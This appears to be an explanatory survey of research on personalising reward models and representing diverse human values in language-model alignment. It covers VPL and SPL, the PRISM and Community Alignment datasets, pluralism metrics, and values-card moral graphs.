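VPL's objective has an unwanted solution in which the encoder outputs the same standard distribution for every user. This makes the penalty zero, and the reward model can then ignore z and behave like an ordinary pooled model. *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that this often happens. The failure is called posterior collapse because the distribution inferred from the data (the posterior) no longer contains any information about the user.

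Kim and Kim give two reasons why VPL's reward model learns to ignore z. Noisy choices between long texts are hard to compress into a few numbers, so z is unreliable. The reward model also receives the whole prompt and response, which is enough to predict many choices without knowing the user. On the UltraFeedback data with four types of user, VPL collapsed in this way at all three penalty strengths they tried, with both of the Llama 3 models they used.

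Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a user's data creates an imaginary user with the opposite tastes. In a test, this swap changed the sign of a working encoder's mean and left its variance about the same, but it changed neither in a collapsed encoder.

Swap-guided preference learning (SPL) trains the encoder to produce this mirror image by adding a penalty unless the distributions for a user and their swapped copy have opposite means and equal variances. SPL also lets the distribution take shapes other than the bell curve. Information that reverses in a swap shifts the distribution, and information that stays the same stretches or narrows it. The reward model gives z more influence when its signal is clear and less when the user's preferences are uncertain.

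The table shows accuracy with the larger model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

| Reward model | Pets | Two types | Four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.7% | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| VPL | 75.3% | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| SPL | 100% | 63.7% | 62.2% |

SPL did not collapse in any test and took almost no extra computing time. It gained nearly five points over the standard model with four types of user, but only about one point with two. VPL was no better than the standard model on either UltraFeedback test. With two types, 91% of the numbers in z still varied between users, so VPL had not fully collapsed. A latent variable can therefore vary between users without improving the predictions.

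In the original tests with two types, VPL outperformed the standard model by 25 points with GPT-2 and 29 with Llama 2. Its advantage seems to depend heavily on the set-up. Kim and Kim used the same kinds of artificial users, so their results don't show how well either method works for real people.

### Shared features and personal weights

A simpler design describes every response by the same learned features and gives each user a personal weight for each feature:

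R = λ₁φ₁ + λ₂φ₂ + … + λⱼφⱼ

The features φ come from everyone's comparisons, so only the weights λ have to be estimated for a new user. The model is like the tenant's utility function for flats, except that nobody names the attributes in advance. Boston University's *Teaching AI to Personalize* describes one such method, Personalization via Reward Factorization, which adapts responses to individuals without extensive retraining or very large datasets.

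Suppose the features turn out to measure detail and warmth. Anna has weights of 1 and 0.5, and Ben has −1 and 0.5. One response scores 2 for detail and 0 for warmth, and another scores 0 and 1. Anna values them at 2 and 0.5, so she picks the detailed response with a probability of 82%. Ben values them at −2 and 0.5, so he picks the detailed response with a probability of 8%.

The reward model can't bypass the user's weights the way it can bypass z in VPL, but it may still learn nearly the same weights for everyone. The tradeoff is some loss of flexibility. For example, the model can't represent a user who likes warmth only in short answers unless training produces a feature for that combination.

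### How much users have to differ

A system that learns shared features needs its users to disagree. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) proves a theorem about how much disagreement it needs. The theorem concerns regret, the reward a user loses when the system's top-ranked response is not the one the user would value most.

If users are diverse enough, a simple greedy algorithm keeps the expected total regret below a fixed limit however long the system runs. The algorithm refits its model after each choice and favours responses with high estimated scores. If users are not diverse enough, any algorithm in a broad class will, in some cases, have total regret that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions.

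Users are "diverse enough" if their weights together cover every direction in which a mistake about the features could change somebody's best response. This holds if no combination of features leaves every user indifferent. Suppose all users have weights of (2, 1) or (−2, −1) on detail and warmth. Adding one unit of detail to a response and removing two of warmth then leaves its value unchanged for all of them. Their choices reveal only the total of twice the detail plus the warmth, however many such users take part. Adding a user with weights of (2, −1) makes it possible to separate the two features. With ten features, leaving no such combination requires at least ten users whose weights differ in this way. Learning can still be fast when this condition fails, if the features that nobody's choices reveal never affect anyone's best response.

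The theorem assumes that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of shared features and that each user's favourite response beats the next best by some minimum margin. The interviews about kidney patients give reason to doubt both assumptions for moral choices. Kang's online simulation ran 400,000 rounds of one comparison each with ten users, an average of 40,000 comparisons per user. Nearly all the regret came early, as the theorem predicts, but this isn't evidence that a few answers are enough for a new user.

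Evidence from language models is mixed on whether personalised methods do better than pooled ones. Kang cites studies in which they do, and another in which pooled methods often match or beat them. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), personal weights improved predictions of how high a person's ratings would be, but not of how the person would rank the responses, which is what a system needs to know to choose a response for them.

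### Starting from a description

A developer can also give the model a description of the user instead of comparisons. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) starts from a 57-item questionnaire about values. In one of its studies, 51 people rated how strongly responses expressed particular values, and they gave the highest ratings to the values the researchers had steered towards. The steering therefore worked, but a user may hold a value without wanting to see it in every answer.

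People's own words can be very informative. Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues, in *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, gave users' past reviews and descriptions of products or books to GPT-5 and asked it to recommend items. It did about as well as a conventional system trained on around a million ratings or purchases, and combining the two kinds of data worked better than either alone. Unlike a click, which records only one choice, a review can explain which characteristics a person liked. The items came from Amazon and Goodreads, though, and preferences about AI responses may be harder to put into words. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found that people's priorities among abstract qualities revealed little about how much length mattered to them, and that concrete requests revealed more.

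The cheapest description is a group label, such as a nationality. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, turn such a label into examples without asking anyone in the group:

1. They choose a persona, such as a country, a political affiliation or a style of conversation, and collect relevant questions with possible answers.
2. An algorithm starts with random answers and changes them one at a time. It looks for the set in which a pretrained language model can best predict each answer from the others.
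3. A chat model receives these questions and answers as examples and then predicts the persona's answers to new questions.

With Llama 3.1 70B, the invented examples worked about as well as real ones. The model predicted a country's most common answer 71.7% of the time with invented examples and 71.2% with real survey answers. For American political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. When Mahbub and colleagues altered the examples so that just as many were correct but they were less consistent with one another, accuracy on both surveys fell by about eight points. On the survey of countries, the altered examples worked no better than giving the model the label alone.

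Coherence may help because it gives the model a consistent picture of the persona, but real groups are less consistent. A model can get a country's most common answer right every time and still be wrong about nearly half its people. Predictions improved significantly for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents, who have less in common with one another. They improved a lot for Turkey and Jordan, did not improve significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and got worse for Brazil. For groups that the training data represent poorly, Mahbub and colleagues recommend asking people the questions on which the model is least certain, which worked better than collecting the same number of answers to arbitrary questions.

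For an individual user, a group label can do more harm than good. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, adding demographic information made predictions less accurate. In *personalization in practice*, a study of 1,200 people's preferences, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues describe a double bind for marginalised groups. A system that uses their identity may stereotype them, and one that ignores it may give generic answers that don't fit their lives. Asking for a few comparisons avoids some of this risk, because the system can learn that a user wants brevity without guessing it from their age or nationality. But VPL may still assign a user to a familiar cluster on little evidence, as it would if Ben had picked two short answers because he was in a hurry.

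### How much knowing the user helps

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Zervas, 2026) measured the benefit of choosing among responses that several language models had already produced. The baseline always used the model with the highest average utility across users. A system that chose a response using only the prompt had a predicted win rate of 54% against this baseline, where 50% would mean no improvement. Adding the user's preferences raised the predicted rate to 65%.

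Stating the user's preferences in the baseline model's prompt worked about as well as choosing among responses, and doing both worked better still. Using the prompt is much simpler for a developer, because choosing among responses means generating several and discarding all but one. Picking a model before it had responded gave worse results. These win rates are predicted from estimated preferences, so they don't show how often actual users would have preferred the selected response.

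*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) also found evidence that users differ a lot. It compared individual users' rankings of language models with the overall ranking. On one measure, the correlation was only 0.04, and 57% of users had a correlation near zero or below. With Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess, the correlation was 0.43. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since a ranking based on one person's choices is less certain than one based on everyone's.

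### How far to trust the tests

Researchers often test personalisation with invented users and a language model as the judge. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, checked this practice with 550 real conversations from 50 users. Language models extracted facts about each user and chose which were relevant to a new prompt. The models then wrote responses using the facts that human annotators had judged relevant.

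Problems appeared at every stage. Just over half of the doubtful facts were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from a single translation request that someone was learning French. The annotators considered about 20% of the facts relevant to a given prompt, compared with 40–60% for the models. The annotators also judged 54.6% of the personalised responses no better than generic ones, even though these responses used only facts that people had approved.

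Language models acting as judges rated the personalised responses higher than people did. The best judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at only about 0.37, and reward models trained on the human ratings reached about 0.3. Some judges gave higher scores to responses that mentioned a fact about the user, but such mentions hardly affected people's ratings.

Mentioning a user's personal details can make an answer worse. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples in which a model asked to define the time value of money added advice based on the user's personal circumstances. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) found that the more aggressively models used personal memories, the less often people preferred the result.

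Other research is more favourable to model judges. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a model agreed with the majority of human annotators in 90% of cases. But the nine annotators, all graduate students in computer science, judged which of two responses was more personalised and useful. That may be easier to agree on than whether a user would want the personalisation at all. The form of the question also matters. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested five model judges on 403 scenarios and found them unreliable at judging single responses, but much better at comparing two.

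The human ratings are also limited, because Zhang and colleagues' annotators were judging on behalf of strangers and their ratings correlated at only about 0.33. The users themselves might have liked more or fewer of the personalised responses. A better test would collect a person's choices, fit the model to some of them, and check whether it predicts the rest better than a strong pooled model does. Artificial users can't replace people in such a test, because researchers decide what those users like.

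## The Community Alignment dataset: collecting preferences in five countries

A system can learn how people differ only if they compare options that reveal the difference. Suppose two people tell a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. One wants a reply that draws on her faith, and the other wants secular comfort. If the developers show both people the same two secular replies, they may well pick the same one, and the data won't show that they disagree. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, use this example to argue that standard preference datasets miss common differences in values. They built the Community Alignment dataset to avoid this problem.

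### PRISM: ratings linked to people

The most diverse public dataset before Community Alignment was PRISM. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. Participants first answered a survey about their background and what they wanted from AI. Most then had six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models from a pool of 21 replied to each opening message. The participant rated every reply on a slider, recorded as a number from 1 to 100, and continued with the highest-rated model.

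PRISM links every rating in its 8,011 conversations to a profile of the person who gave it, whereas HH-RLHF does not. Its slider also records how strongly someone prefers a reply, although two people who like a reply equally may score it differently, for example 80 and 60. PRISM includes samples matched to census data for the United Kingdom and the United States, but overall its participants are disproportionately white, Western and educated.

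In the survey, participants agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, rating them 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. Ratings for alignment with their own values averaged 54 and varied widely. These general ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons participants later gave for preferring particular replies.

### People vary more than models do

To find out whether models' replies vary as much as people's preferences, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples were nationally representative by age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or a wedding toast, and picked one of four replies to each. One was the default reply of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. The researchers selected the other three to represent two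 opposing values and a balance between them.

Most of the requests tested one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey:

- **Traditional or secular-rational:** religion, family ties, authority and national pride, as opposed to reason and openness to social change.
- **Survival or self-expression:** economic and physical security, as opposed to individual autonomy, diversity and a say in decisions.

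A traditional choice scored 0, a balanced one 0.5 and a secular-rational one 1, and a person's score was the average of their choices. Someone who picked two traditional replies, one balanced and one secular-rational would score 0.375. The other dimension worked the same way, with survival at 0. In every country, the scores centred near the balanced point but spread widely in all directions. The distributions looked similar across countries, so nationality would be a poor predictor of which replies a person preferred.

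The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests freely, and GPT-4o judged which value each answer leaned towards. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on both dimensions. The models leaned less strongly this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

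The 41% figure probably overstates the mismatch. Participants often chose the default Llama reply, from 35% of the time in India to 61% in the United States. Zhang and colleagues left these choices out of the main analysis because the default usually expressed the same values as one of the other replies, which would have skewed the scores. Only about 14 of each person's 20 requests concerned these two dimensions, so a typical American had five or six choices left for both scores together. Scores based on so few choices vary a lot by chance, while each model's score is an average over all the requests. But chance does not explain why the models lean the same way, and many people still scored on the survival side when the researchers included the default choices.

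### Four similar replies and four different ones

Developers usually produce candidate replies by running a model several times at a high temperature, which makes its word choices more random. Zhang and colleagues found that four such replies included at least one traditional reply only 15% of the time, on average across models, and at least one survival reply 30% of the time. If the chance were the same for every request, about 4% of single replies would be traditional, since 1 − 0.96⁴ is about 0.15. A developer would then need 23 independent replies for a 60% chance of at least one traditional reply.

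Negatively correlated sampling makes a reply less likely if the set already contains a similar one. Zhang and colleagues did this by prompting one model to write all four replies together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60%, and the share with a survival reply to 53%, although neither value appeared in the instruction.

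The table paraphrases GPT-4o's replies to a user who is procrastinating and wants to chat. The numbers are invented and show how strongly each reply pushes the user back to work.

| Independent replies | Push | Replies written together | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of course! Are you avoiding something specific? | 0 | Yes, you may need a break or some company | −1 |
| Of course! What are you putting off? | 0 | Yes, but let's talk through your task | 1 |
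| Of course! It happens to everyone | 0 | Try working for five minutes first | 1 |
| Of course! Talking about the task may help | 0.2 | Yes, life isn't all about productivity | −1 |

Suppose half of users want a push and score each reply by its number, while the other half want a break and score it by the negative of that number. With four options, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of picking one as exp(score) for that option divided by the sum of exp(score) for all four. When the replies are written together, users who want a push pick one of the two that provide it 88% of the time, and users who want a break do so 12% of the time. One choice therefore identifies the kind of user with 88% probability. When the replies are independent, the most informative choice is the last reply, which users who want a push pick 29% of the time and users who want a break pick 21% of the time.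 Picking it raises the probability that a user wants a push from 50% to only 57%.

### What models learned from the two kinds of data

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on training with the opening messages from PRISM. They compared PRISM's original replies with two new sets from Llama 3.3 70B, one independent and one negatively correlated. GPT-4o picked the reply in each set that best fitted a given value, and the researchers trained models on these choices. GPT-4o then judged whether the trained model's replies fitted the value better than the original model's. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained Llama 3.3 70B after supervised fine-tuning (training on the chosen replies) and after DPO. A result of 50% means no change.

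| Value | Independent, one model | Independent, 21 models (PRISM) | Negatively correlated, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |

Taking replies from 21 models instead of one made little difference, because the models resembled one another. Negatively correlated sampling also did best with the other two training methods, on both sizes of Llama, with scores from 55% to 88%. It was less reliable when the researchers put ten examples in the prompt instead of training the model. For survival values, the smaller Llama scored 42.8% with negatively correlated examples and 49.4% with examples from PRISM.

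GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results in this experiment, so no human preferences were involved. The results still show a problem with independent replies, because training on them failed to teach a model even the preferences of a fairly consistent artificial judge. They are weaker evidence that the new method would capture what people want. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two dimensions of value. Adding unusual replies also does not settle how to combine people's choices, and it could change how a pooled reward model ranks two ordinary replies.

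### The 233,319 comparisons and what they leave out

For Community Alignment, the researchers hired 3,603 people in the same five countries. Annotators first responded to prepared prompts and then wrote their own, choosing among four replies at each turn of a conversation. On the first turn, Llama 3.3 70B generated three of the replies together, and the fourth was its default reply. On later turns, it generated all four together.

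| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The larger number of choices per person makes the dataset more useful for personalisation. Because several people answered the same prompt, researchers can measure disagreement directly. For 44% of comparisons, annotators also explained their choice in writing.

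The prepared prompts avoid many of the subjects on which values clash most. The researchers told the model that generated them to exclude politics, human rights, misinformation, and physical and mental health, among other topics, though annotators could still raise such subjects in their own prompts. The replies are also limited because they all came from Llama. If Llama did not produce a view when prompted for diverse values, annotators could not choose it.

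The annotators are also less varied than the survey participants. All of them had to know some English, and most had a university education. In India, 69% were men and 74% were under 35. Among the Americans, 33% described themselves as left-leaning and 17% as right-leaning. People over 55 often had trouble with the software and needed help by video call. The researchers provide a subset of 2,215 people that roughly matches each country on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education or politics.

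*PLURAL* (2026) covers more countries, 20 in its first version, by turning answers to an existing values survey into about 500,000 synthetic comparisons. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan found that models trained on it represented their national values better. The method avoids recruiting annotators in every country, but it assumes that general attitudes carry over to preferences about chatbot replies. Zhang and colleagues' survey gives some reason to doubt this, because the two dimensions barely separated countries on everyday requests, although they had done so in the survey they came from.

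### What people ask for in their own words

People choosing among four replies also cannot ask for something that none of the replies offers. PRISM's survey had asked participants to describe, in a few sentences, how an AI system should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the 1,500 answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, with 49% asking for it, followed by friendliness and care at 23%.

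People who asked for truth meant different things by it. Most just asked for facts or accuracy. Some wanted information from all sides so they could judge for themselves, while others wanted reliable sources or expert consensus. A smaller group referred to science or peer review, and a few wanted facts that are unpopular or that they thought political correctness suppresses. When most experts agree on a question, a reply that gives every view equal weight would satisfy some of these people and mislead others. A reward model with a single score for truthfulness would have to favour one of these meanings or blend them.

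People disagreed on other points. Of the 15% who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails (limits on what the system will say), 65% wanted them and 23% objected, often calling them censorship. Many people also set conditions that a choice between two replies cannot record, for example that the system should never sound human unless asked.

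The percentages cover only what participants thought to mention. The same participants gave factuality a very high average rating when asked about it directly, so many of the 51% who did not mention truth probably value it too. The categories are also uncertain, because two human coders reached an agreement of 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

People may want the truth but fail to recognise it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found factual claims in 12, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the reply with the most mistakes. Training on such choices could make a model less truthful, against the user's stated wishes. People may also reward a model for agreeing with them, though the evidence from Community Alignment's American annotators is mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports a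 10-point preference for more agreeable replies when users made false factual claims, but a 14-point preference for less agreeable ones when users made contested claims about themselves.

### How raters and rating scales change a model

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests how much the choice of raters affects a trained model. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated replies to prompts about gender. Each person rated five replies from 1 to 5 for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression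 on ordered ratings, so they don't correspond to points on the scale.

The researchers then trained seven language models with DPO on ratings from different groups. Training on women's ratings instead of men's made the models' replies about 3.5 percentage points less toxic. Using liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', or white participants' instead of Black participants', raised the replies' emotional awareness by about 5 points.

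The format of the ratings had a larger effect. The table shows how much toxicity fell compared with the untrained models.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Five-point scale, every rating kept | 0.242 |
| Three-point scale, every rating kept | 0.225 |
| Two-point scale, neutral ratings dropped | 0.198 |
| Five-point scale, average for each reply | 0.229 |
| Five-point scale, majority vote | 0.158 |
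| Five-point scale, one rater for each reply | 0.146 |
| Five-point scale, unanimous replies only | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, since keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking a majority vote. Some of this advantage may come from having more data. Each reply had about three raters, so keeping every rating provides roughly three times as many examples as a majority vote. Raters also differed by at least one point in about 85% of cases, so requiring unanimity discards most of the data. But averaging the ratings also leaves only one per reply, and it did nearly as well as keeping them all. This suggests that much of the information lost in a majority vote is about how strongly people felt.

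GPT-4o mini scored the trained models' toxicity by one standard for everybody. The experiment therefore shows that detailed ratings helped make models less toxic by that standard, but not that the models better represented the raters' disagreements.

### What counts as evidence of pluralism

A claim about pluralism needs evidence suited to the kind of pluralism claimed and to the people the model is supposed to represent. Wu and Bodhwani set out what evidence each kind requires.

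They suggest two measures for Overton pluralism. Coverage is the share of people's views that the model presents, and validity is the share of the views it presents that people support. If people support three positions on car-free streets, a model that lists all three and adds two that nobody supports has 100% coverage and 60% validity. Reporting coverage alone would reward a model for inventing views. Only four of the 29 studies that met the survey's criteria tested Overton pluralism, and none of the four did so for particular countries or subgroups.

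Steerable pluralism requires that, when a model is given a perspective, its answers move closer to those of people who hold it. Suppose 70% of a group would choose option A, and a model chooses it 60% of the time by default and 95% of the time when told to answer as a member of the group. The model responded to the instruction, but its error grew from 10 points to 25 because it exaggerated the group's view. Zhang and colleagues' trained models moved towards GPT-4o's version of traditional values, so the next test would be whether people with traditional values prefer the models' replies.

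For distributional pluralism, researchers can compare how often people and the model give each answer. One measure of the difference is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of proportions. If people split 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers and the model splits 70%, 30% and 0%, the distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten would choose. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend checking for missing answers as well as measuring the distance.

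A distance of zero can also hide large errors, as in the earlier example of a model that swaps the preferences of two equal groups, here between options A and B:

| | People choosing A | Model choosing A | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Second group | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

For the first group, people choose B with probability 0.2 and the model chooses it with probability 0.8, so the distance is (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6. The errors cancel out completely only because the groups are the same size. If the first group made up 60% of the population, people would choose A 56% of the time and the model would choose it 44% of the time. The overall distance would then be 0.12, still only a fifth of the error within each group.

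Researchers can detect such reversals by reporting results for each subgroup, but only if each subgroup has enough people. With ten randomly chosen respondents, the minimum for Community Alignment's shared prompts, an observed 50% split has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. Dividing those ten people by age or religion would leave too few in each group for a reliable estimate. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to report the size of each subgroup, the uncertainty of each estimate, and how they collected the candidate replies.

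Even a model that matched every subgroup's answers might misrepresent people's reasons for giving them. Showing that a model represents those reasons requires evidence about them, which Community Alignment's written explanations could help provide.

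## The moral graph: asking people for their values in words

The kidney interviews showed that people can make the same choice for different reasons. Someone who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious, or she may be giving in to social pressure. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that choices are poor evidence of values. An assistant that helps her work longer hours serves her in the first case but probably not in the second. Some researchers therefore ask people what matters to them and record the answers in words.

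### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call preference a "thin" concept, because it ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason. "Thick" concepts such as health, humour and honesty both describe and judge an option. In their account, people construct preferences from thick concepts in three stages. They evaluate the options by each value that seems relevant, weigh these evaluations against one another where they can, and then make a decision, which is the only stage that a dataset of choices records.

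People can't always weigh their values against each other. Suppose someone can stay in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to rank the two options, which would make her preferences incomplete, but a reward model would still give each one a score.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept the use of scores for narrow tasks. People who buy groceries or plan a trip are usually willing to trade quality against cost, so a reward model can represent what they want. This is harder for a general assistant, because it works in many situations and its user's preferences change over the years.

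For such systems, they propose norms suited to the system's role. A good general assistant, for example, would admit when it is unsure what a user wants, help with hard choices without pretending to know the answer, and refuse to hurt other people. They think RLHF already relies partly on such norms. An annotator who picks the less harmful of two replies is applying a standard of harmlessness, and may not be reporting which reply she would prefer to receive.

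They want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its norms. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers would favour such a model, but a negotiated norm could give copyright holders a veto. Where people have not agreed, developers could use norms that people would hypothetically accept, though somebody would have to work out what those are.

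### Words still have to become choices

The strongest reply is that a system still has to make trade-offs when it acts on values. Suppose a user who values both honesty and kindness shows an assistant a poem she has written for a competition. The assistant could list the poem's faults or praise its best lines, but it has to send some reply. If it is critical in some cases and encouraging in others, an analyst could use those choices to estimate how much weight it gives to honesty and how much to kindness. Developers who avoid stating these weights leave them to be determined by the model.

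The three-stage account contains the same step, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues name reinforcement learning with several rewards as one way to model it. When values can't readily be compared, they would have the assistant explain the options and leave the decision to the user. This works for the question about moving abroad, but not for a kidney exchange, where the system has to choose a patient, or for the poem, where the assistant makes the trade-off by choosing the tone of its reply.

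Still, reasons can help a model predict how a trade-off changes with the situation. Suppose the user wants criticism because she has time to revise the poem. If the competition had closed yesterday, the same reason would favour encouragement. A model given only the fact that she had once picked a critical reply would probably criticise her again.

Edelman and colleagues argue that a principle written as free text can be a political slogan or too vague to apply to a new case. They want structured formats that limit what counts as a value without deciding which values people should hold. They acknowledge that this approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

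### Values cards

The "values card" comes from Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They define a value by what a person pays attention to when choosing, as long as it matters to her beyond the practical needs of the choice. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend will check that it is open, which is only a practical need. She may also consider whether it allows an intimate conversation, which reveals more about what she cares about.

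A card has a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. This makes it more specific than a word like "honesty", which could refer to several cards. In trying to be honest, one person might attend to how strong the evidence for a claim is, another to how a listener could misunderstand it, and a third to whether the words feel true to her.

In a trial with 500 Americans, each participant chose one of three difficult requests to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

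GPT-4 then interviewed participants about what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If a participant replied with a rule or a slogan, GPT-4 could ask what good it protects, when the participant had lived by it, or whom they admired for living by it. GPT-4 then drafted a card for the participant to correct. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, 97% of participants ended up with a card.

### Building a graph and selecting a value

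WeBuildAI combined its participants' models by voting. Klingefjord and colleagues reject voting on values because it favours common views over wiser ones that fewer people have reached. They ask instead whether one value is wiser than another in a particular context. They call one value wiser than another if someone who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second, because the first either captures what was important about the second or balances it against a further concern.

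To collect these judgments, GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser. If a majority agrees, the graph gets an arrow from the old value to the new one in that context. In the homework case, participants agreed that moving from discipline to curiosity was an improvement, since both aim at a sense of achievement. They did not rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, which is a different good.

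Suppose a small graph for the homework request contains five values. Participants agree that curiosity is wiser than obedience, rewards and discipline, and that finding out why the child avoids homework is wiser than curiosity. This gives four arrows. The method ranks the values with PageRank, which Google's founders developed to rank web pages. In PageRank, an imaginary walker usually follows an arrow but sometimes jumps to a random value, and each value's score is the share of time the walker spends there. The scores in the table are based on the usual 85% chance of following an arrow, and a random jump whenever no arrow leads onwards.

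| Value | Arrows from | PageRank |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | None | 9% |
| Rewards | None | 9% |
| Discipline | None | 9% |
| Curiosity | Obedience, rewards, discipline | 34% |
| Finding the cause | Curiosity | 38% |

PageRank selects finding the cause because its single arrow comes from a highly ranked value. Counting arrows would instead select curiosity, by three to one. Nobody has to compare finding the cause directly with discipline, because people have compared each with curiosity. Inferring a ranking this way assumes that "wiser" is transitive.

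The result also depends on how many less wise values the graph contains. If seven values led to curiosity instead of three, curiosity would narrowly come first, even though participants had judged finding the cause to be wiser. Merging similar cards can therefore change the winner. In the trial, GPT-4 decided which cards expressed the same value, and 95% of participants felt the merged card represented them well.

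To train a model, developers would identify the context of a conversation, look up the highest-ranked value for that context, and have people or another model rate possible replies by how well they follow that value's card. These ratings could serve as the reward in RLHF.

### What the trial showed

The participants matched the US population on age, sex and political affiliation, and took a median of 15 minutes. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. OpenAI funded the trial, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's early report on it, *OpenAI x DFT*.

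Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented and 75.2% gained respect for the other participants. When participants saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, 89% thought their value's position was fair. On every relevant question, satisfaction was higher than in two comparison exercises in which 300 people each voted on short statements.

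People may find being interviewed about their lives more satisfying than voting on statements, regardless of how their answers are used. The study could have tested for this with a control group that had the same interview but then saw its values in a randomly arranged graph. An appendix to the paper presents the 89% figure as the share of people who endorsed the winning value over their own, but someone can think a result fair and still disagree with it. The researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph, so the figures cannot show whether doing so would lead to better answers for the girl or the parent.

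The evidence on the values themselves is also ambiguous. Participants approved cards written for other requests 38.3% of the time and cards written for their own 38.2% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the cards apply to new situations, but cards too vague to guide anyone would produce the same result.

The researchers also looked at 60 interviews with people who had had or considered an abortion. The most common value, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of them. It rose to the top of the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly when the researchers counted direct votes. They take this as a sign that the graph can find expertise without anyone appointing experts. This is only one case, though, and the 60 interviews produced 20 different values.

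### GATE: questioning a user about a task

When an interview concerns one user's wishes, researchers can check the answers against that user's later choices. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) did this in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, with a method called generative active task elicitation (GATE). GPT-4 questioned each participant for up to five minutes, then used the transcript to predict the participant's judgments on new cases. In one version GPT-4 invented examples for the participant to judge, in another it asked yes-or-no questions, and in a third it asked open questions.

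The study had 388 participants and three tasks: recommending articles, judging when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which email addresses a website should accept. For comparison, some participants wrote a short paragraph about their preferences instead of answering questions. The researchers scored each prediction by the probability GPT-4 gave to the participant's actual answer. For example, a prediction of 80% for "yes" scored 0.8 if the participant said yes and 0.2 if they said no.

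GATE did better than written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when speed of learning also counted. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs on all three tasks, though on the moral task the sample was too small to rule out chance. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing, and often less so.

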